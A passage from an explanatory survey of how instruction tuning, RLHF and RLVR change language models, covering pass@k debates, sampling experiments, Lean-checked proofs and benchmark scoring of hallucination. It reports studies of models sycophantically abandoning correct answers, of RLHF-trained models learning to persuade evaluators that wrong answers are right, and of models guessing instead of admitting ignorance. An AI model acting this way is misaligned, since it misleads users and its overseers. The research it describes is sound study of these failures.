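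This evidence shows that preference tuning can reward sycophancy, but not that all sycophancy begins there. Yao and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions at each available stage, adding a line such as "I think the answer is B" where B was wrong. They separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far the suggestion moved it:

$$\text{lead}=\log p(\text{own answer})-\log p(\text{suggested answer}),$$

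$$\text{push}=\text{lead without the suggestion}-\text{lead with it}.$$

A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, a lead of about 1.1 in log-odds. A tuned model that gives them 98% and 1% has a lead of about 4.6. A push of 2 would reverse the base model's preference but leave the tuned model's answer unchanged. Counting changed answers would therefore make the tuned model look more independent, even though the suggestion moved both models equally.

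All the base models already moved towards suggested answers, and they moved more when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Yao and colleagues compared pairs of suggestions to see which moved the model further, and the order was the same before and after tuning in 196 of 200 cases. Next-token training could easily produce this, because in ordinary text a professor's statement is good evidence about what comes next.

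A different effect appeared when the user objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or another answer. The base models mostly kept their correct answers, though one abandoned them more often on questions where its lead was small. Every tuned checkpoint abandoned equally firm answers more often than its base model did. Even on the fifth of questions where their lead was largest, the released models abandoned between 6% and 52% of their correct answers.

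Naming a wrong alternative had a stronger effect. In reply to "I think the answer is B", the tuned models switched on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question changed only 12% to 52% of their answers. OLMo 2 changed all of its firmest answers at every stage of tuning. The tuned version of Qwen 2.5 was an exception, changing only about a quarter of its firmest answers, a smaller share than its base model.

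The chat format does not account for the difference, because the researchers also ran the base models inside the chat template, except for OLMo 2's, which stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. The difference appeared after instruction tuning, before any preference training. In Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1, the instruction-tuned checkpoint gave in most often and DPO reduced the problem, whereas in OLMo 2 each stage made it worse. A reward for approval therefore isn't the only cause. The example responses in instruction tuning may already teach models to be agreeable, though the study did not examine that text. It also covered mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

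### Convincing answers and correct ones

Raters may also approve a wrong answer because they miss the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied this with question answering and programming tasks, where answers could be checked separately. It concludes that training on an imperfect reward led models to exploit human evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them that wrong answers were right.

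In a control experiment, the researchers kept the reinforcement learning but rewarded the model only for correct answers to questions and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or even fell. In question answering, the reward ignored the model's explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so evaluators tended to say they were unsure. A reward model trained on these evaluators' judgements would have given little reward for the improvement in correctness.

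The control suggests that the models learned to persuade because the reward was imperfect, not because of reinforcement learning itself. In the control, tuning for correctness also made answers correct more often. Ordinary preference tuning has produced gains since InstructGPT, one of the newer models that improved on TruthfulQA's early scores. More recent gains are harder to attribute to one stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Olmo 3 base model answered 56% of school mathematics problems correctly in a single attempt, while Instruct answered 80% and Think 93%. Both tuned versions had also been through instruction tuning and RLVR, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to preference tuning.

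Concentrating a model's output on its most common answer improves accuracy only if that answer is right. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each mathematics problem and took the most common one. This raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, because Think's answers already agreed. The same procedure lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, where the most common answer was often the misconception the question was designed to test.

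### How far the fencing view holds for RLHF

Good evidence on accuracy supports the view that tuning only restricts the base model's outputs. With 16 attempts at each school mathematics problem, the Olmo 3 base model and its tuned versions all solved between 94% and 97% of the problems. The tuned versions were far more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but the base model could already solve nearly all of these problems within 16.

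Sampling settings can have a similar effect to tuning. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. With ordinary sampling, the base model scored 63.5% and the tuned version 75.9%. When they lowered the temperature to 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, the scores rose to 78.0% and 78.5%. Most of the tuned model's advantage had come from avoiding unlikely tokens, which a sampling program can do without any training. This result does not hold for every model. The tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 still outscored the base model at the lower temperature, 63% to 54%.

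Yang and colleagues also tested whether a few words could make a base model behave like a tuned one. Llama 3 70B wrote the response, but wherever its most likely token had a low probability, a smaller tuned model supplied one word. Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor fell afterwards. The researchers take this as support for the idea that tuning mainly steers a model towards openings such as "Sure", after which the base model already has a narrow range of continuations. However, the method replaces the base model's least certain choices, so it may itself cause some of the narrowing. The branching factor also doesn't measure whether the text is correct.

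The two models' activations are also consistent with narrowing. Li, Shi and colleagues trained probes to predict upcoming tokens from the activations of Llama 2 7B and its tuned version. The probes predicted the tuned model's text from the base model's activations better than they predicted the base model's text from the tuned model's activations. One would expect this if the tuned model writes a subset of what the base model can write.

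If preference tuning only filtered a model's outputs, the underlying predictor would be unchanged, and further fine-tuning should have brought the tuned models level with their base models at predicting ordinary text, but it didn't. The filter view also fails to account for the shift towards user approval, unless one says that tuning blocked correct answers. The base models could already write replies that give in to the user, so in the strict sense tuning added no new output. But when users objected without giving a reason, the base models usually kept their correct answers, while the tuned models often dropped them.

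## Before and after training on checkable answers

RLVR grades answers against a key, so a model gets no credit for pleasing the user, as it can with a human rater. This training can more than double a model's accuracy in mathematics. Researchers mostly argue about whether the improvement can be explained without assuming that training adds new ability.

### One training step

Many of the studies use an algorithm called GRPO, or a close relative. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts at one problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

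$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Leaving aside limits on step size, the parameters $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

which raises the probability of the right attempts and lowers that of the wrong ones. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, whether it was the decisive step or an irrelevant remark. If all eight attempts are right, or all are wrong, nothing stands out from the average and the problem has no effect on the model.

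### Pass@k and the crossover

To estimate pass@k for a problem, researchers draw $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. The estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With ten attempts, two of them correct, and $k=5$, the fraction is 56/252, so pass@5 is 78%. An estimate from only five attempts would be either 0 or 1, which is much noisier. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

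That average can rise for small $k$ and fall for large $k$. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and the trained model solves them 95% and 0.1% of the time.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model is three times as accurate in a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when each gets seven attempts. The trained model can still find the second solution, but now only once in a thousand attempts, so with 10,000 attempts both models would score almost 100%.

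The training step may explain this. When the model makes eight attempts at each problem, it gets a mixture of right and wrong answers on the first problem 94% of the time, so that problem nearly always changes the model. On the second, all eight attempts are wrong 85% of the time, so that problem usually doesn't change it. Because the model uses the same parameters for both problems, learning habits that help with the first can make it less likely to use the approach the second one needs.

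### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossovers like this in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models led when given few attempts, but the base models usually overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts per problem ($k=128$).

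In one of their own runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss came later. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. Three ended with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on this test, and all six did on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. Their claim that base models consistently surpass trained ones is therefore too strong, although the decline later in training is clear.

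Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. In a comparison on only two problems, the base model gave the trained model's solutions about as high a probability as its own more likely solutions.

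By contrast, a small model that learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did better than its base model at every $k$. This method, called distillation, is ordinary next-token prediction on another model's text, so in this comparison training to predict better text, rather than to earn rewards, widened the range of problems the model could solve.

### Sampling as a substitute for training

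If RLVR only concentrates the base model's output on solutions it already favours, a sampling method should be able to do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by sampling whole responses $y$ in proportion to $p(y)^{\alpha}$, where $p(y)$ is the base model's probability for the response. The paper used $\alpha=4$, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

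Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, which is not equivalent to raising the probabilities of whole solutions to a power. Suppose one opening step leads to a single solution with probability 40%, and another leads to two solutions with probability 30% each. Low temperature favours the second opening because its total probability is 60%. Raising each solution's probability to the fourth power gives the first opening a weight of $0.4^4=0.0256$ and the second a weight of $2\times0.3^4=0.0162$, which favours the first opening because it leads to the most probable single solution.

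The program can't compute these weights for every possible response, so it writes part of a solution, picks a random point, and rewrites everything after it. It is more likely to keep the new version if the base model assigns it a higher probability. It repeats this many times without using an answer key, and generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
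|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sampling from $p^{4}$ | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RLVR on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, sampling raised the base model's score by 25 points, compared with 29 for RLVR. The sampling program selects only for likelihood, so on these problems the whole solutions that were most likely under the base model were also more often correct. We can't expect the same on questions with a popular wrong answer.

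Karan and Du also report beating RLVR by wide margins with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. This is weaker evidence about sampling, because their RLVR run barely raised Phi's mathematics score (40.0% to 40.6%) and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

### A few changed tokens

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared the token choices of base models and their trained versions. At each token of a base model's solutions to MATH500 problems, it recorded which token the trained model would have chosen after the same text. Across four pairs of models, the two disagreed at about 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model's probability was spread over several tokens. Where they disagreed, the trained model's choice ranked second, on average, by the base model's probabilities. The paper's text says that the trained model never chose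 a token outside the base model's top five, but its table shows this happening at between 0.01% and 0.12% of positions.

Replacing the base model's token at every disagreement made its accuracy exactly that of the trained model. This was almost bound to happen because both models always took their top token, so replacing each one on which they differ reproduces the trained model's output. The control is more informative because inserting random alternatives instead did no better than leaving the base model alone. It therefore matters which token the trained model picks.

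Akgül and colleagues conclude that RLVR selects among existing abilities and does not create new ones. But changing a few tokens can produce a very different text. In the parity task, the choice between continuing and stopping determined whether the model worked through the full solution or guessed with even odds. If a solution requires the base model's second most likely token at ten points, each with a probability of 10%, the model will pick all ten only about once in ten billion attempts.

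Their second experiment supports their claim better. They sampled 1,000 attempts by a base model at 50 problems that it solved only some of the time. They then trained the model once on those attempts, making tokens from right attempts more likely and tokens from wrong attempts less likely at the points where the model was uncertain. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 35.1% to 47.2%. Two published RLVR versions of the same model scored 41.0% and 48.5%. Training those versions cost an estimated $600 and $6,300 respectively, compared with $5 for this method. The method still needs an answer key, but the only solutions it needs are ones the base model already writes. So for this model, most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy didn't depend on discovering anything during training.

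### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k gives full credit for a lucky answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning for some of the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 school mathematics problems they checked, and to five of the six AIME problems. But one of the two base-model solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts $437+2\times234$, which it calculates as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it reaches the correct answer of 73. The method is right, but a strict marker would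 reject the solution.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, which checks only the answer. When an attempt counted only if its reasoning was also correct, the base model stayed behind at every $k$ on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

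Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each solution and checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand, but they acknowledge that it makes mistakes. It may also favor the explicit working that RLVR tends to produce. Unlike ordinary pass@k, the result therefore depends on the model's judgments.

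They also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 10% of the time. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.26. Sound attempts score 0.64 above that on average and unsound ones 0.16 below it, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer. This doesn't work if a bad method reaches the right answer as often as a good one. In their training run, many correct answers to the easier problems still came with flawed reasoning late in training.

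### Problems the base model never solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines problems that the base model failed to solve in any of 256 attempts. A noticeable share of them became solvable during RLVR. The overall pass@256 did not reflect this gain, because a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable.

Chance alone would produce some of these gains. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in a second batch of 256 without any training. A second experiment in the paper avoids this difficulty by scoring whole tests. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rates raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard tests, while training on easier problems could lower it. The losses Yue and colleagues measured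 may therefore come partly from continuing to train on problems the model already solves.

Training could enable a model to solve problems that it almost never solved before, without teaching it any new step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the solution 0.08% of the time. At 95% per step, it does so 36% of the time. Training on short problems could produce that improvement, because the model solves them often enough to earn rewards.

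Longer training has had mixed results. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* reports new patterns of reasoning in its models but also acknowledges a loss in pass@k. *ProRL* suggests that earlier runs covered only one subject and stopped too soon for the model to explore. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that extending a run caused a sudden drop in programming scores, and that resetting the reference model allowed progress to resume.

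In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's models with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem. The second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388 of 3,404 problems. The trained model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved another 175. The trained model's gains were mostly outside mathematics, in puzzles such as colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours. With 8,192 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems and the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. The starting model had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it had already learned to reason at length before RLVR began.

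### Combining skills

Another test is whether a model can combine two skills it has learned. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 3 and 5 can make 25 as $(2+3)\times5$. After reinforcement learning alone, models solved problems with more numbers than any in training, and used arrangements of operations that did not appear in training. They learned shallow, balanced expressions first and continued to struggle with ones nested towards the right, such as $a-(b\times(c-d))$. This pattern suggests that the models were reusing solutions to smaller subproblems.

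*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining two problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Compared with RLVR on single problems, training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages over individual attempts, so they don't show whether the base models would have solved the same chains given thousands of tries.

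Training a model on separate skills often isn't enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often reached over 69% on individual mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. On problems that needed a different kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for combining them.

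*Select and Improve* (2026) traces the difference to earlier training. Its models had to solve chains of algebra problems, using each result in the next problem. When instruction tuning had included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without them, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each part. The paper notes that this conflicts with an earlier experiment in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had. In these studies, RLVR can extend a model's ability to combine skills well beyond the earlier examples, but it doesn't reliably teach a model to combine them in the first place.

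### Why the results differ

The published comparisons use different models, different amounts of training and very different values of $k$.

| Comparison | Attempts per problem | Solved before RLVR | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, 150 steps | 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |
| Yue and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, 450 steps | 256 | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, second ProRL model | 1,024 to 16,384 | 75.3% | 71.6% |
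| Wu and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B, mathematics | 4,096 or 8,192 | 55.9% | 54.6% |

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, on school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. It clearly did for most of the problems, but pure sharpening would not be expected to raise pass@256, and the increase is at least as consistent with some expansion. Their better evidence is that probes for reasoning mistakes worked about equally well at all 13 checkpoints, so training didn't seem to give the network a clearer representation of errors.

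The small OLMo model also stands out in Wu and colleagues' results, with 83 mathematics problems gained and 104 lost, compared with nine gained and 62 lost for the second ProRL model. A model with less prior training may have more left to learn. *LUMOS* (2026) offers some support for this, as it found that RLVR had a large advantage over instruction tuning at 7 billion parameters and a much smaller one at 32 billion. The paper concludes that RLVR builds real ability in smaller models and mostly improves sampling in larger ones.

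The starting model can also be too weak for RLVR to help. In the comparisons that Akgül and colleagues collected, the same RLVR recipe raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.9% to 46.1% but left Mistral 7B at about 5.5%. Before training, Mistral had solved only 7% of the school mathematics problems, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

The choice of $k$ matters because the two sides are partly measuring different things. If the base model solves a problem once in 5,000 tries, it will probably fail in 256 attempts but succeed in 16,384, so the trained model's ability to solve it looks new at the smaller $k$ and old at the larger one. Both descriptions are accurate, but a person using the trained model will see a new ability.

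### Rewards with no information in them

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the training rewards were random. If a coin toss decides each reward, a right attempt is no more likely than a wrong one to beat its group's average, and the rewards on average make no attempt more or less likely. They can't have taught the models any mathematics, so the improvement must come from some other part of the procedure. One possible explanation is the limit that common algorithms place on each training step, which may hold back unlikely tokens more than likely ones. If so, training would make the tokens the model already favors even more likely, whatever the rewards were.

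Lowering the sampling temperature, which like random rewards adds no information about the answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 49.6% to 69.0%. The same change raised Phi-3.5-mini's score only from 40.0% to 47.8%. Random rewards could therefore help Qwen and do little for another model.

Critics reply that Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. If it had memorised the answers, sharpening would make it give them more often, and the higher score would measure recall instead of reasoning. This is compatible with the first explanation, since a model's most likely answer might be right because the model memorised it. Wen and colleagues raise the same possibility for MATH500 and say it is hard to settle without knowing Qwen's training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, also treats contamination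 as an obstacle to resolving it.

Problems written after pretraining avoid this difficulty, so the 2025 AIME result matters more than its 30 problems would suggest. The random-reward result also weakens some of the evidence for the fencing view, because both the sampling experiment and the token comparison relied heavily on Qwen models and MATH500, where an unusually large share of the improvement may have come from abilities the models already had.

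### Admitting ignorance

A checker that rewards only right answers scores "I don't know" no higher than a wrong guess. If two of a group of eight attempts are right, an "I don't know" and a wrong guess each get −0.58. If none is right, each gets zero. Training therefore never reinforces an admission of ignorance, and discourages it whenever another attempt in the group is right. Over many problems, this should make a model less willing to admit that it doesn't know. Researchers have called this effect of reinforcement learning a "hallucination tax".

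If every training problem has an answer, the model never earns a reward for noticing that a question leaves out necessary information. Developers could include some unanswerable problems and reward the model for pointing out what is missing.

Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed a different remedy, which is to reward the model for its stated confidence as well as its answer. Suppose the model gives an answer along with a probability $q$ that the answer is right, and let $c$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward of this kind is

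$$r=c-(q-c)^2.$$

For a question that the model gets right 30% of the time, claiming 90% confidence earns an average of −0.27, while claiming 30% earns 0.09. In general, if the model is right with probability $p$, it earns the most by stating $q=p$, for an average of $p^2$. It therefore earns more by being right more often and by accurately stating how often it is right. Without the first term, it could avoid every penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

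This changes what the model says about its answers but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. It also requires an answer key during training, so it works on questions without one only if the model carries the habit over to them.

### Questions without an answer key

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RLVR as fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the result. Most requests to chat models can't be checked this way, though the gains from RLVR could still carry over to them.

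Karan and Du ran a small test of this. They gave 805 general requests, such as for film reviews and help with emails, to models trained with RLVR on mathematics, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the responses with its own. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 7.1% to 7.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.8% to 16.7% for Phi-3.5-mini. Sampling from the sharpened base model scored higher still, at 8.6% and 17.7%. So the mathematical training did no harm here and may have helped a little. But the win rate measures which response GPT-4 Turbo preferred, and a film review could win even if it got the plot wrong.

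## Models in use: proofs, invented facts and gamed checks

Researchers can compare a model before and after training only if they have access to both versions, so the experiments above mostly use small or medium-sized open models. The products most people use run on larger models, usually with tools for searching the web and running code. Their results show the combined effect of every kind of training at full scale, but can't be traced to any one kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training recipes or release the base models behind their current products. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can give the base model of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship since September 2026, ten thousand attempts at a problem that Astra solved to see whether the base model could solve it too.

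### Proofs that nobody had written

A model's correct proof of a previously unproved conjecture can't be a copy, because no training corpus contains a proof of it. By July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, AI systems had made significant contributions of this kind without human help. Epoch, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, gives the example of the unit distance problem, which is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane.

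In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results from an unreleased version of Astra. Each problem had gone unsolved for at least ten years, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and proofs that a computer can check. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists group theory, coding theory and lattice cryptography among the fields in which OpenAI claims results for Astra. OpenAI writes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model generated the mathematical arguments, while its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

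Lean is a language for writing proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, then accepts or rejects the whole proof. It ignores how natural a step looks or how often mathematicians have used it, so a proof that is merely plausible fails. A writer can leave a gap by typing "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without justification, but Quartz reports that OpenAI's ten proofs contain no such gaps.

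A person still has to confirm that the code states the right problem. If a typo creates a condition that no number can satisfy, such as being both above and below 10, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about such numbers. SiliconANGLE (2026) says that people have to check the problem statements for the ten results, and that mathematicians also have to judge whether the results matter. None had been peer reviewed when OpenAI announced them.

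A proof in ordinary prose is much harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. A fluent argument with a false step could pass for a proof until a specialist reads it closely, so the critics' warning about plausible text applies to these attempts in a way it doesn't to a proof in Lean.

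Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. According to SiliconANGLE, an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were correct, but Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, objected that GPT-5 had found them in published papers he hadn't known about.

A success rate also can't be calculated from the ten successes alone. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems and failed, but OpenAI did not disclose how many. The article called for a test on a set of open problems fixed in advance, with every failure counted.

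A month later, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom describe a set of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems on his site for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and Epoch AI gives it one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra, one of five AI systems in the first round, solved two of the 68 problems (3%).

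Epoch's results page lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved since then, including any that people solved without AI. As of late October, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model that Epoch had tested was June 2026. All of these solutions came later, so the models can't have learned them in training. An older solution could still exist in a forgotten paper, as the GPT-5 episode showed.

### Does plausibility explain a new proof?

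Given a request to prove a well-known open conjecture, a model that predicts its training corpus well would most likely produce a failed attempt, a partial result or a remark that the question is open, because that is what people have written about it. A complete and correct proof would be an unlikely continuation. But a new proof consists mostly of standard manipulations and known lemmas, and any of these might look natural in its place. Next-token training on mathematical text is a reasonable explanation for how a model learns them.

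Plausibility alone is a poor explanation of how the steps of a proof fit together. A long proof has many points where several continuations look equally natural but only some work, so a system that chose by plausibility alone would almost never finish it. Something has to favour the continuations that work. Reward training may have made them more probable, or the model may go back when its reasoning reaches a dead end. It may also run code that exposes a mistake, which Epoch's test allows, and in that case the tools account for part of the success.

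The published proofs don't show how much each of these contributed, or whether RLVR adds new ability. Testing the latter would require giving Astra's base model the same problems. But the proofs do rule out the strongest version of the critics' claim, that a language model is right only by chance or because it has seen the answer. Random choices essentially never produce a long proof that Lean accepts. Two successes in 68 attempts is a low rate, but mathematicians had tried these problems and failed to solve them.

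### Inventing an answer

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude described a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" that trades on the New York Stock Exchange, though the initials don't match. All three answers were plausible text but wrong, and none of the chatbots said it didn't know.

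The theorems about facts that appear once in training explain why a base model would invent such things, but not why a finished product still does, since developers can train a model to admit ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and shows how much models can differ in this.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
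|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two percentage points higher on accuracy but gives almost three times as many false answers. When it answers, it is right about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly half the time for the newer model.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models encourages this. Most benchmarks, like an RLVR checker that rewards only right answers, give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong guess. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, so a version that guesses has an advantage even if nobody wants it to.

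Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points and the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p-(1-p)L,$$

which is above zero only when $p>L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With penalties of three and nine points, the thresholds are 75% and 90%.

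Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects whether a fix for hallucination looks worthwhile. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of late 2025 and tried a simple fix. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The percentages of wrong answers below are the published accuracy minus the published score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, so rounding could shift them by a point.

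| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, two answers compared | Wrong, two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Comparing two answers cut errors by a third to two thirds, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer that adopted it would fall in any ranking based on accuracy. The method works because invented details tend to differ between attempts. It can't catch a misconception that the model repeats both times, which may partly explain why so many errors remained.

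The researchers then told the models how the answers would be scored. The scores below are averages per question, with one point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Penalty not stated, single answer | Penalty stated, single answer | Penalty stated, two answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

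Stating the penalty raised all four scores, even without the second answer. The instruction contained no facts about the questions, so the models must already have had some information about which of their answers were doubtful and had not been using it. They still didn't use it enough. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero with single answers, so a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

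When the instructions were to make a best guess, with no penalty, the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Accuracy rose slightly for all four models, for instance from 71% to 73% for Gemini. So when the scoring rules were stated, the more careful procedure never lowered a model's score.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting this fix. It doesn't show that such scores cause chatbots to hallucinate. OpenAI released the newer of its two models despite its slightly lower accuracy, which suggests that developers can resist the pressure. The comparison between companies' products is also rough, because the researchers used default settings and didn't adjust for cost. The figures don't describe the models of late 2026 either. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially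 since the early models.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can still decline to answer. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Scientific American interviewed two members of the team about why this was progress on hallucination. OpenAI has not published what in the model's training led it to abstain.

### Hallucinations as guesses

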